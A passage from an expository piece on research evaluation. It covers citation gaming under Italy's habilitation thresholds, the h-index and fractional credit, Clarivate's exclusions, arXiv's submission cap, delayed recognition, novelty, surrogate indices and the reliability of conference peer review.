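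inwardness = 100 × (citations from papers with an author in the country) ÷ (all citations to the country's papers)

The level of inwardness does not show whether a country is cheating. Large countries have high inwardness because they write more of the papers that could cite them. International collaboration also raises it, since a joint Italian and French paper counts as domestic for both countries. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked at how inwardness changed between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, a group of eleven rich countries.

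Italian inwardness started at 20.6 percent, the sixth highest in the group, and rose in step with that of Britain, Germany and France until about 2009. It then rose faster, reaching 30.7 percent by 2016, second only to the United States.

| Rise in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
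| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

After 2008 Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 research fields. Before the reform it had been in line with the other countries in most of them.

Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. One was a burst of international collaboration, which would have raised inwardness, but they found none, and Italy ended the period with the lowest rate of collaboration among the European countries. The other was that Italian researchers may have specialised in narrower topics, leaving them fewer papers to cite other than their own. The data don't rule this out, but researchers across most fields would have had to narrow their focus at the same time, in Italy alone, just as the rules changed. Two earlier studies they cite also point towards incentives. In one, scientists who needed the habilitation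 cited themselves significantly more after 2010. In the other, self-citation among Italian engineers peaked in 2013, at the time of the second habilitation round.

Inwardness began to accelerate shortly before the new rules took effect because the measure assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper. When an author in 2013 cites a 2009 paper by a colleague in the same department, that raises inwardness for 2009.

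The apparent gaming may have given Italian papers from 2016 about 7 percent more citations than they would otherwise have had. This estimate assumes that, without gaming, inwardness would have risen after 2008 by 3.55 points, the average elsewhere, to about 26 percent. It also assumes that extra domestic citations account for the whole gap between that figure and the actual 30.7 percent. A 7 percent increase is modest for a country, but it could easily decide the outcome for a candidate just below a threshold. It could also hurt honest candidates later, because ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round.

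Two details weaken the case somewhat. Germany's inwardness also rose well above the average without comparable national thresholds, so a few points of extra growth can have other causes. The 23 fields also include the arts and humanities and the social sciences, where the habilitation rules didn't count citations. Baccini and colleagues warn that Scopus covers those fields poorly, so the result there may be an artefact. Strategic citation is still the most plausible explanation for the sciences. Inwardness can't show whether Italian research became better or worse. Thresholds that inflated citations may also have made some people work harder.

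### How the h-index lost touch with prizes

A score can also become a worse measure of quality even when nobody is trying to raise it. Koltun and Hafner took the 1,000 most cited researchers they could identify in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. They checked who had received Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards, national academy memberships and other selective honours, and when. For each year, they compared the researchers' rankings by h-index and by number of awards.

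The main measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which compares scientists' rankings by h-index and by awards, pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the Scopus data for physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010. By 2019 it had dropped to 0.00, so h-index was no longer correlated with awards among the physicists in this elite group.

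The proposed explanation is that papers now list many more authors. In 1980, 84 percent of the highly cited physicists averaged fewer than ten co-authors per paper, while in 2019, 68 percent averaged more than a hundred. Large physics collaborations list every member as an author on every paper, and each of those thousands of people receives full credit for the citations in their h-index.

Koltun and Hafner's proposed remedy, h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. Suppose the seven papers in the earlier example, with 50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1 citations, have 10, 3, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 1 authors. Dividing gives shares of 5, 6, 3, 3, 5, 1 and 1. Five papers have a share of at least 3, but only three have at least 4, so the h-frac is 3, compared with an h-index of 5.

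Averaged over the four fields and both databases, dividing the credit removed the decline.

| Agreement with awards (average τ) | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|
| Awards up to 1989 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Awards up to 2019 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Predicting awards five years ahead, from 2004 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Predicting awards five years ahead, from 2014 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The repair helps, but only to a limited extent. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.32 means that the two rankings agree on about 66 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Awards are also a proxy for quality, and three quarters of the researchers had none.

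Part of the decline may come from how Koltun and Hafner chose their sample. They selected people by the citations they had accumulated by 2020, which narrows the range of citation counts in the sample, most of all in the latest years. A narrower range tends to weaken the correlation, as it does among a funder's highest scorers. Koltun and Hafner found similar results when they repeated the analysis on the less-cited half of each field, but the people in that half had been selected the same way.

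All of this could happen without gaming. A particle physicist may be named on a thousand papers simply because of the collaboration's authorship policy. Some of the wider change could still be strategic, because the decline persisted when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than a hundred co-authors, and researchers in ordinary teams can add colleagues' names as favours. In 1981, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price recommended dividing credit, partly to discourage this. Koltun and Hafner did not examine self-citation, so their data can't be used to distinguish honest team growth from traded authorship.

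It is also unclear how well h-frac would work as a target. It did well over a period when almost nobody's job depended on it. If universities used it in hiring, a senior researcher would gain by leaving a junior colleague's name off a paper, and the omission would not show up in the index.

### Manipulation and the response of index owners

Self-citation is the simplest way to inflate a citation count, and the easiest to remove. A citation club is harder to detect. Suppose five researchers each write four papers a year, and each paper cites two papers by every other member. Each researcher gains 32 citations a year without any self-citation. Other researchers buy citations from brokers, who place them in papers they control. Paper mills are businesses that sell finished manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications. A mill's paper adds to the buyer's publication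 count, and its references can add to other customers' citation counts.

Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers that universities advertise and compete over. The list has become a useful record of how an index owner reacts to manipulation. It starts from the top 1 percent of papers by citations in each field and year. Clarivate then excludes people for excessive self-citation, citation rings, publishing an abnormal number of papers, or research misconduct. It detects rings by looking for unusual sources of citations among countries, institutions, journals and individuals.

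According to Retraction Watch, Clarivate excluded about 500 people from its list of highly cited researchers in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, over 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. The 2025 list named 6,868 people, or roughly three for every exclusion. Clarivate (2025) attributes 432 of that year's exclusions to extreme publication rates. These totals are a poor guide to how fast manipulation is growing, because in 2025 the company began applying its criteria to everyone, having previously made some checks by hand for particular regions or disciplines. Exclusion doesn't prove cheating, but the totals do show that a large minority of records at the very top of the citation distribution look suspicious to the list's compilers.

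Mathematics caused the most trouble because it is a small field, where a modest number of coordinated papers can push someone into the top 1 percent. Clarivate's David Pendlebury told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the category, with "all the markings of people gaming". The company dropped mathematics in 2023 and restored it in 2025 with 65 researchers. An outside mathematician, Domingo Docampo, first checked the names with an algorithm that weights each citation by the quality of the work it comes from. Clarivate also stopped counting highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before. About 60 percent of the previous year's researchers reappeared in 2025, compared with the usual 70 percent.

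Clarivate's 2026 list of highly cited researchers, published in November, names 6,802 people. *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布* (王 and 宛, 2026) reports that Clarivate again checked for extremely prolific authors, excessive self-citation and abnormal patterns of publication and citation.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies research practices, publishes warning signs alongside scientists' scores instead of removing people from the rankings. His *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026) ranks scientists with and without self-citations and adjusts for co-authorship. It also gives the ratio of citations to citing papers. If 300 citations come from only 50 papers, each of those papers cites the scientist six times on average. This could point to a close-knit group citing one another or to a small, productive specialty,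 and a reader has to look into the case to find out which. Ioannidis warns that some websites present the rankings as absolute evidence of excellence.

High output can have an innocent explanation. Borji reports that 22 authors each published over 200 papers in the first half of 2024, and takes this as a sign that some authors contribute nothing to their papers. But 16 of the 22 have exactly the same total, 216, so they most likely belong to one large collaboration that lists all its members on every paper.

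### When papers become cheap

Paper counts used to be somewhat informative because papers took a long time to write. AI tools have weakened that constraint, and submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication, have grown faster as a result. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. By September 2026, only two years later, the monthly figure had nearly doubled again to 40,363. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years.

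Some of this growth is ordinary research done faster, and arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. But its staff describe "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami" papers, which split one study into several publications. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and using a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. Those authors may want longer publication lists, but the figures don't show why they submit so many papers.

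On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. In January it had begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it had announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. A single month is weak evidence of the cap's effect, since submissions vary with the season and might have grown faster without the cap.

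The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. A group of five could still post ten papers a month with all five names on each. The rule is therefore better at stopping individuals from flooding moderators than at preventing inflated publication counts. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours moderators have available, and so penalises people whose AI tools let them finish good studies in days.

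Papers that are easy to produce also make citations easy to produce, since every new paper comes with a reference list. The size of this effect depends on the database. When Koltun and Hafner collected their data in 2020, Google Scholar counted citations from preprints, but Scopus did not index arXiv. Field normalisation offers partial protection because it cancels inflation that affects everyone in a field equally, but it does not correct for authors who inflate their counts more than others in their field. Developers who train AI systems with predicted citations as the reward would carry over the same errors.

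### Restricting the counts or keeping them

Reformers disagree about how much of this system to keep. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of cell biologists, focuses on the journal impact factor. It asks institutions not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute measure of the quality of individual articles, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. As the earlier example showed, citations within a journal can be so skewed that its average is a poor guide to any one article. The declaration still allows the use of citation counts for individual articles.

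The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015, accepts indicators as support for expert judgement. Its ten principles include adjusting for field, letting researchers check the data about them, and using several indicators because a single one is easier to game. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, formed in Europe in 2022, go further by committing to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

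The Italian case is weaker evidence against the Leiden approach than Baccini and colleagues think. They argue that Italy used three indicators and a committee, and researchers gamed the system anyway. But two of the three indicators were calculated from the same citations, self-citations counted, and the committee could not approve a candidate who missed the thresholds, apart from some exceptions in the first round. A system with more independent indicators and no fixed cut-off might have been harder to game. Their result does show that a committee adds little protection if candidates must meet numerical thresholds before it can consider them.

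Defenders of metrics reply that expert panels also have serious faults. Panels are expensive, as the year-long British assessment shows, and their members can favour a friend or former student while giving respectable academic reasons. A public threshold at least excludes a friend who has published almost nothing. Favouritism was a concern in Italy, where the same 2010 law barred departments from appointing close relatives of their own professors. Supporters also argue that metrics are more objective than peer review and give researchers a reason to produce more and better work.

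A minimum citation count can limit favouritism, but only by blocking the weakest appointments. A committee can still pass over an excellent outsider for a well-connected candidate who meets the minimum. Connections can also help that candidate meet it, because friends who would favour the candidate on a committee can also cite the candidate's papers.

The case for citation counts is stronger when a ministry uses them to divide money among whole universities. Citations agree closely with expert review at that level, and if all universities inflate their counts by a similar amount, their shares hardly change. But a university that receives money for citations has a reason to reward its staff for them. In Italy, individuals faced this pressure directly, because the rules also required local hiring committees to weigh publication and citation metrics when ranking candidates who already had the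 habilitation.

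## Research whose value shows late

Citations take years to accumulate, so anyone who scores papers by them has to choose a citation window, the number of years after publication in which citations count. A short window gives a score in time for a decision but misses later citations, and the value of some research becomes clear only after decades.

The choice of citation window matters even for whole journals. *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) compares total citations per paper with a field-normalised score that covers only the year of publication and the next three. The totals keep growing as papers age, but the short-window score hardly changes, so it can undervalue journals whose papers stay in use for a long time.

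### How common delayed recognition is

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts few citations for years and then a sudden burst. Early studies looked for such papers with hand-picked thresholds, such as a minimum number of quiet years, so how many they found depended on the thresholds. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the thresholds with a "beauty coefficient", *B*, which can be calculated for any paper with at least one citation.

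The calculation starts with the number of citations *c* that the paper received in each year *t* after publication. A straight line ℓ runs from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, the actual count is subtracted from the height of the line, and the gap is divided by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is 0. The coefficient is the sum of the results:

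*B* = Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − *c*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ max(1, *c*<sub>t</sub>)

An invented paper that peaks at 12 citations in its sixth year has a *B* of 14:

| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is widest in year 4, which Ke and colleagues would call the paper's awakening time. That year still adds less to *B* than year 3, because the paper already had two citations. *B* would be 0 if the paper's citations had grown in a straight line to the same peak, and negative if they had risen quickly and then levelled off.

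Ke and colleagues computed *B* for 22 million papers from the sciences and social sciences. The values ranged continuously from ordinary papers to extreme cases, with no natural cutoff for sleeping beauties. About 66 percent of the papers had a positive *B*, but this can mean only a slightly slow start. The cutoff for the top 1 percent was also fairly low, at about 33. A paper with no citations through its tenth year and seven in its eleventh would exceed it, with a *B* of 35.

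One extreme case is a 1958 paper by Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide. Its awakening year is 2007, shortly after the isolation of graphene made its method widely useful. Another is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, which has an awakening year of 1994. Physicists had argued about that paper from the start, so a paper can also have a high *B* if it was famous long before it was heavily cited.

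Other researchers describe delayed recognition as rare. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) reports that highly cited papers commonly get most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that the chance of awakening after a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. These findings are compatible with a continuous range of delay, since most papers sit near the ordinary end. An evaluator who dismisses an uncited fifteen-year-old paper will usually be right but occasionally miss something very important.

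In 1980, Eugene Garfield, who pioneered citation indexing, published a paper on delayed recognition that was itself slow to be recognized. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), it had only 10 citations by 2004, when van Raan introduced the term "sleeping beauty" for such papers. Citations picked up in 2007, and the paper gained 20 more in four years. This was still a small rise, and some of the new citations may simply have come from authors looking for the origins of a newly popular topic.

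A paper can be recognized late even when its early readers made no mistake. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until network scientists adopted it as a standard test for their algorithms. Reviewers in 1977 could hardly have given it credit for that later use. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest *B*, about 80 percent received at least three quarters of their citations from other fields.

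Scientists and inventors can also recognize the same work at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated *B* separately from citations in papers and in patents for 852,919 biomedical papers. The two values had a correlation of only 0.09, so late recognition by scientists barely predicts late recognition by inventors.

All these figures leave out work whose value nobody has noticed yet. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses the same coefficient and also applies it only to papers with at least one citation.

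### Novel papers and short windows

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that citation delays affect novel papers more than others. A short citation window therefore puts novel research at a disadvantage, whereas random delays would only add noise. The study counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.

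They gave each new pair of journals more weight if the two had little in common. To measure this, they compared how often each had appeared in reference lists alongside every other journal over the previous three years. In their illustration, one journal had appeared with three others 3, 0 and 5 times, and a second with the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity of these two sets of counts, a measure of overlap that runs here from 0 to 1, is 0.81. Pairing the two journals would add 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, to a paper's novelty score, while a pair with no overlap would add 1.

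For example, the measure ranked a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, in the top 1 percent of its field for novelty. The paper reported that the drug blocks an enzyme involved in controlling genes, which suggested that the drug might also treat cancer. It cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, giving the paper a score of 6.89.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan scored 661,643 papers from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. They compared both groups with the roughly 89 percent of papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list.

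| Compared with papers with no new pairs | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations after 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| Same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| Same, counting only citations from the home field | 10% lower | no clear difference |
| Shortest window with a clear advantage | 9 years | 4 years |
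| Impact factor of the journal | 10% lower | 17% lower |

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited when citations were counted over less than three years. This was also true of moderately novel papers when the count covered less than five years. A funder counting citations over two years would therefore mark down a group of papers that a 15-year count would favour.

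Novel papers in high-impact journals also gained citations more slowly than ordinary papers in those journals, so journal placement didn't explain the delay. Novel papers appeared in lower-impact journals than comparable work, but the reason is unclear. Editors may reject them to protect their journal's impact factor, which covers only two years of papers, or authors may not submit them to the leading journals.

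Highly novel papers do have a long-run advantage, but it is small in absolute terms. About 1 percent of papers reach the most-cited 1 percent, so 57 percent higher odds give a highly novel paper a chance of roughly 1.6 percent. Highly novel papers also had 15 percent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth of their field rather than the middle. Novelty is therefore a weak guide to the value of any one paper. The novelty measure also misses breakthroughs that come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation, and some of the results did not hold in the humanities and social sciences.

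If this measure were rewarded directly, an author could raise a paper's score by adding a few references to remote journals. The main version offers some protection by counting a new pair of journals only if another paper reuses it within three years, but this delays the score by three years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan got similar results without this condition, though nobody in their data had a reason to pad a reference list to appear novel.

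### Predicting citations decades ahead

Instead of waiting for late citations, an evaluator could try to predict them. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model from three ingredients. Papers with many citations attract more, interest in any paper eventually fades, and papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the research community responds to them. The predicted number of citations after *t* years is

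*c*(*t*) = *m* [exp(λ Φ((ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1]

where λ is relative fitness, μ sets how soon citations arrive and σ how slowly they fade. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The constant *m* represents the average length of a reference list, which they set at 30. Over a paper's whole life, the total approaches 30 × (e<sup>λ</sup> − 1), or about 52 citations when λ is 1 and 192 when λ is 2.

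"Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact" estimated the fitness (λ), immediacy (μ) and longevity (σ) of physics papers from the 1960s, using each paper's first five years of citations. Twenty-five years later, 93.5 percent of the papers had citation counts within the predicted range. How impressive this is depends on the width of the ranges, since a wide range is easier to hit and less useful for choosing between two papers.

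A short-window score can also fall while lifetime citations rise. The impact factor of the journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the following decade, but by the model's estimate, the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and 2005. The citations were arriving later, so fewer of them counted towards the impact factor.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the model's analysis and got unreasonably large values of μ and λ for 14.75 percent of papers, with very large prediction errors. The λ values for these papers were above 10, which implies more than 660,000 lifetime citations per paper when *m* is 30. They concluded that early citations alone predicted a paper's long-run total better than the model did.

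The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of a short record. They said a standard correction avoids this, and that the model beat the simple method even without the correction. Traag presents the dispute as partly a disagreement about purpose. A simple method may be enough to predict a single citation total, while the model also describes how citations build up year by year.

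The model offers little help with discoveries that take decades to catch on, whichever side is right. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that it cannot account for cases such as Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. They also found that early and long-run citations correlate for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down among those that end up most cited. Early counts are therefore least reliable for these papers, which a funder would most regret missing.

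*Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (2025) finds that early citations and readership on Mendeley, a tool for organising references, are key predictors of long-term impact. Free access and research funding are also associated with higher impact at first, but their advantage shrinks over time. Scoring papers over a short window may therefore give them too much credit for being easy to obtain.

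### The surrogate index

Statisticians face the same timing problem when they evaluate medical treatments and social programmes. A cancer trial may use tumour size as a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome.

The method needs data from an experiment that has measured only early outcomes and from older records that include both early and late outcomes. In the simplest version, analysts use the records to estimate a weight for how strongly each early outcome predicts the late one, then multiply each weight by the experiment's effect on that early outcome.

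Suppose a funder wants to know whether a new grant scheme produces more papers that experts will consider important in twenty years. In records of older papers, each early citation is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance that experts later considered the paper important, and each request for the paper's data with a 0.2 point higher chance. If the scheme raises early citations by 4 per paper and data requests by 10, an index combining the two measures predicts that this chance will rise by 4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points.

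This prediction is valid only under three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The scheme must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the index (the surrogacy assumption). The early outcomes must also predict the late one in the same way in the experiment as in the old records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

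Surrogacy fails when people start to target the early outcomes. If the scheme pays researchers for early citations and they get the extra four by citing one another, the index still predicts a gain of 4 points, but the real gain may be only the 2 points from data requests. Papers from the scheme are then worth less than other papers with the same number of early citations, because some of their citations came from trading. If everyone in the field responds to similar rewards, comparability fails too, because the old records date from when people had less reason to trade citations.

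The index can also mislead without any gaming. If an author's fame attracts both early and late citations, extra early citations for an unknown author may not lead to later ones. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes can make a change look good on early outcomes even though it does harm in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an alternative for such cases.

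The method can work well where nobody is targeting the early outcomes. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They used only the first six quarters of data from one site, plus records from three others to link early and late outcomes, and came close to the programme's measured long-run effect on employment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with a company's revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen with a surrogate index beat the company's existing policy, while one chosen to maximise revenue in the first months did not detectably beat it.

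Online platforms have much more experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months of data in 95 percent of 200 experiments.

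Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. One workshop participant also described "metric gaming", in which a team finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, then sends users a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity rises, but it no longer predicts sixty-day activity as it did before.

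Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. A platform can run one in months or a few years, but a research funder might have to wait decades to validate a surrogate index. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in past studies, which could shorten the wait for later evaluators. A library for research scores would also have to include cases where people were rewarded for the early outcomes.

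### Stepping stones that don't resemble the goal

All these methods are meant to measure progress towards a known late outcome. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that rewarding progress towards an ambitious goal can prevent anyone from reaching it. The steps that lead to the goal may look nothing like it, so scoring by closeness to the goal discards them. The paper's example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

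They tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm produced new networks by copying and varying those with the highest scores. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In a second, which they call novelty search, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. The novelty score gave no credit for approaching the exit, and the program checked for success only so that it could stop. A third version used random scores.

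| Runs that solved the maze | Rewarding closeness | Novelty search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the version that rewarded closeness to the exit needed 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, where robots rewarded for closeness kept getting stuck. Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its best walkers covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

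The hard maze was designed to mislead a score based on straight-line distance. A score based on distance along the corridors would have led the robots out, so the experiment may show only that straight-line distance was a bad proxy. Lehman and Stanley answer that for ambitious problems, nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance. This is persuasive for open-ended research, but less so when experts already have a good idea of those steps.

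The results with the outer walls removed are a more serious problem. Robots could now score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions outside the maze, without learning anything about getting through it. Research has few such limits, since there are endless untried combinations of topics and methods, and most are probably useless. A funder that paid for novelty alone could expect many projects that nobody had tried because they weren't worth trying.

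Novelty search also depends on someone choosing which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which is closely related to the task of reaching a place. When they compared robots only by their final distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. In research, choosing which differences count is itself a judgement about quality. A measure based on pairs of journals, for instance, would give no credit for a new idea that draws on familiar references.

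The comparison with research funding also has limits. In the hard maze, novelty search took about 35,000 trials on average, and the program could recognise success immediately. A funder can support only a small fraction of that many projects, and may not recognise a useful stepping stone for decades. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find promising approaches and then an ordinary objective to refine them, or rewarding both at once.

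## Peer review by experts and its alternatives

Hiring committees, journals and funders can't wait decades to learn which work mattered, so they ask experts to judge it now. Developers of automatic scores also tend to test them against expert judgement, so the experts' reliability limits how informative those tests can be.

### The same papers, two committees

Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this reliability directly. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers picked about a tenth of submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

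| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, includes 118 withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the papers, largely because both rejected most papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If both had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent, so the actual result was closer to chance than to full agreement.

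An acceptance still carries some information. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that the first had not accepted. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for talks or special mention. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Much of the disagreement seems to be honest difference of opinion. After adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in scores came from views that the paper's other reviewers did not share. In 2021, the organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and got responses on 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed. Chairs called the paper borderline in 48 percent of responses, stood by their own decision in 45 percent, and preferred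 the other committee's in 7 percent.

This noise limits how well any automatic score can match the experts. The two committees' average scores in 2021 correlated at 0.59. If their errors were independent, a score that perfectly captured what the committees had in common would correlate at about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with either one. A score that matched one committee much better than this would probably also be predicting its reviewers' individual preferences.

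Journal peer review does no better. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites an average kappa of 0.17 among journal reviewers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also describes a trial in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a medical manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16 percent found none.

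In a 1982 experiment, two psychologists resubmitted published articles, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. Prejudice against unknown institutions may explain some of the rejections.

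### Agreement after discussion

Many researchers believe that reviewing has become more random as conferences have grown, but the evidence depends on which scores are used. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from final scores that two committees at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. In their simulations, new reviewers would again accept 56 percent of the papers accepted in 2023, but only 47 percent of those accepted in 2027.

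These findings are compatible, since Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores up to 2025. Reviewers read one another's comments and the authors' reply before settling on a final score, which brings their scores closer together. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

Reviewers whose scores are closer together need not be more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2025 score changes without giving reviewers any new information, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 percent fell from 61 to 58 percent. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, so this too is a proxy. Real discussions can correct mistakes, which the simulation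 doesn't model. But at NeurIPS in 2021, discussion only raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores from 0.575 to 0.586.

Improving peer review by adding reviewers takes a lot of their time. ICLR 2027 had about three reviews per paper, down from almost four the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to the earlier level would take about fifty working years of reviewers' time and raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5 to 60.8 percent.

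### Do review scores predict anything later?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its review scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

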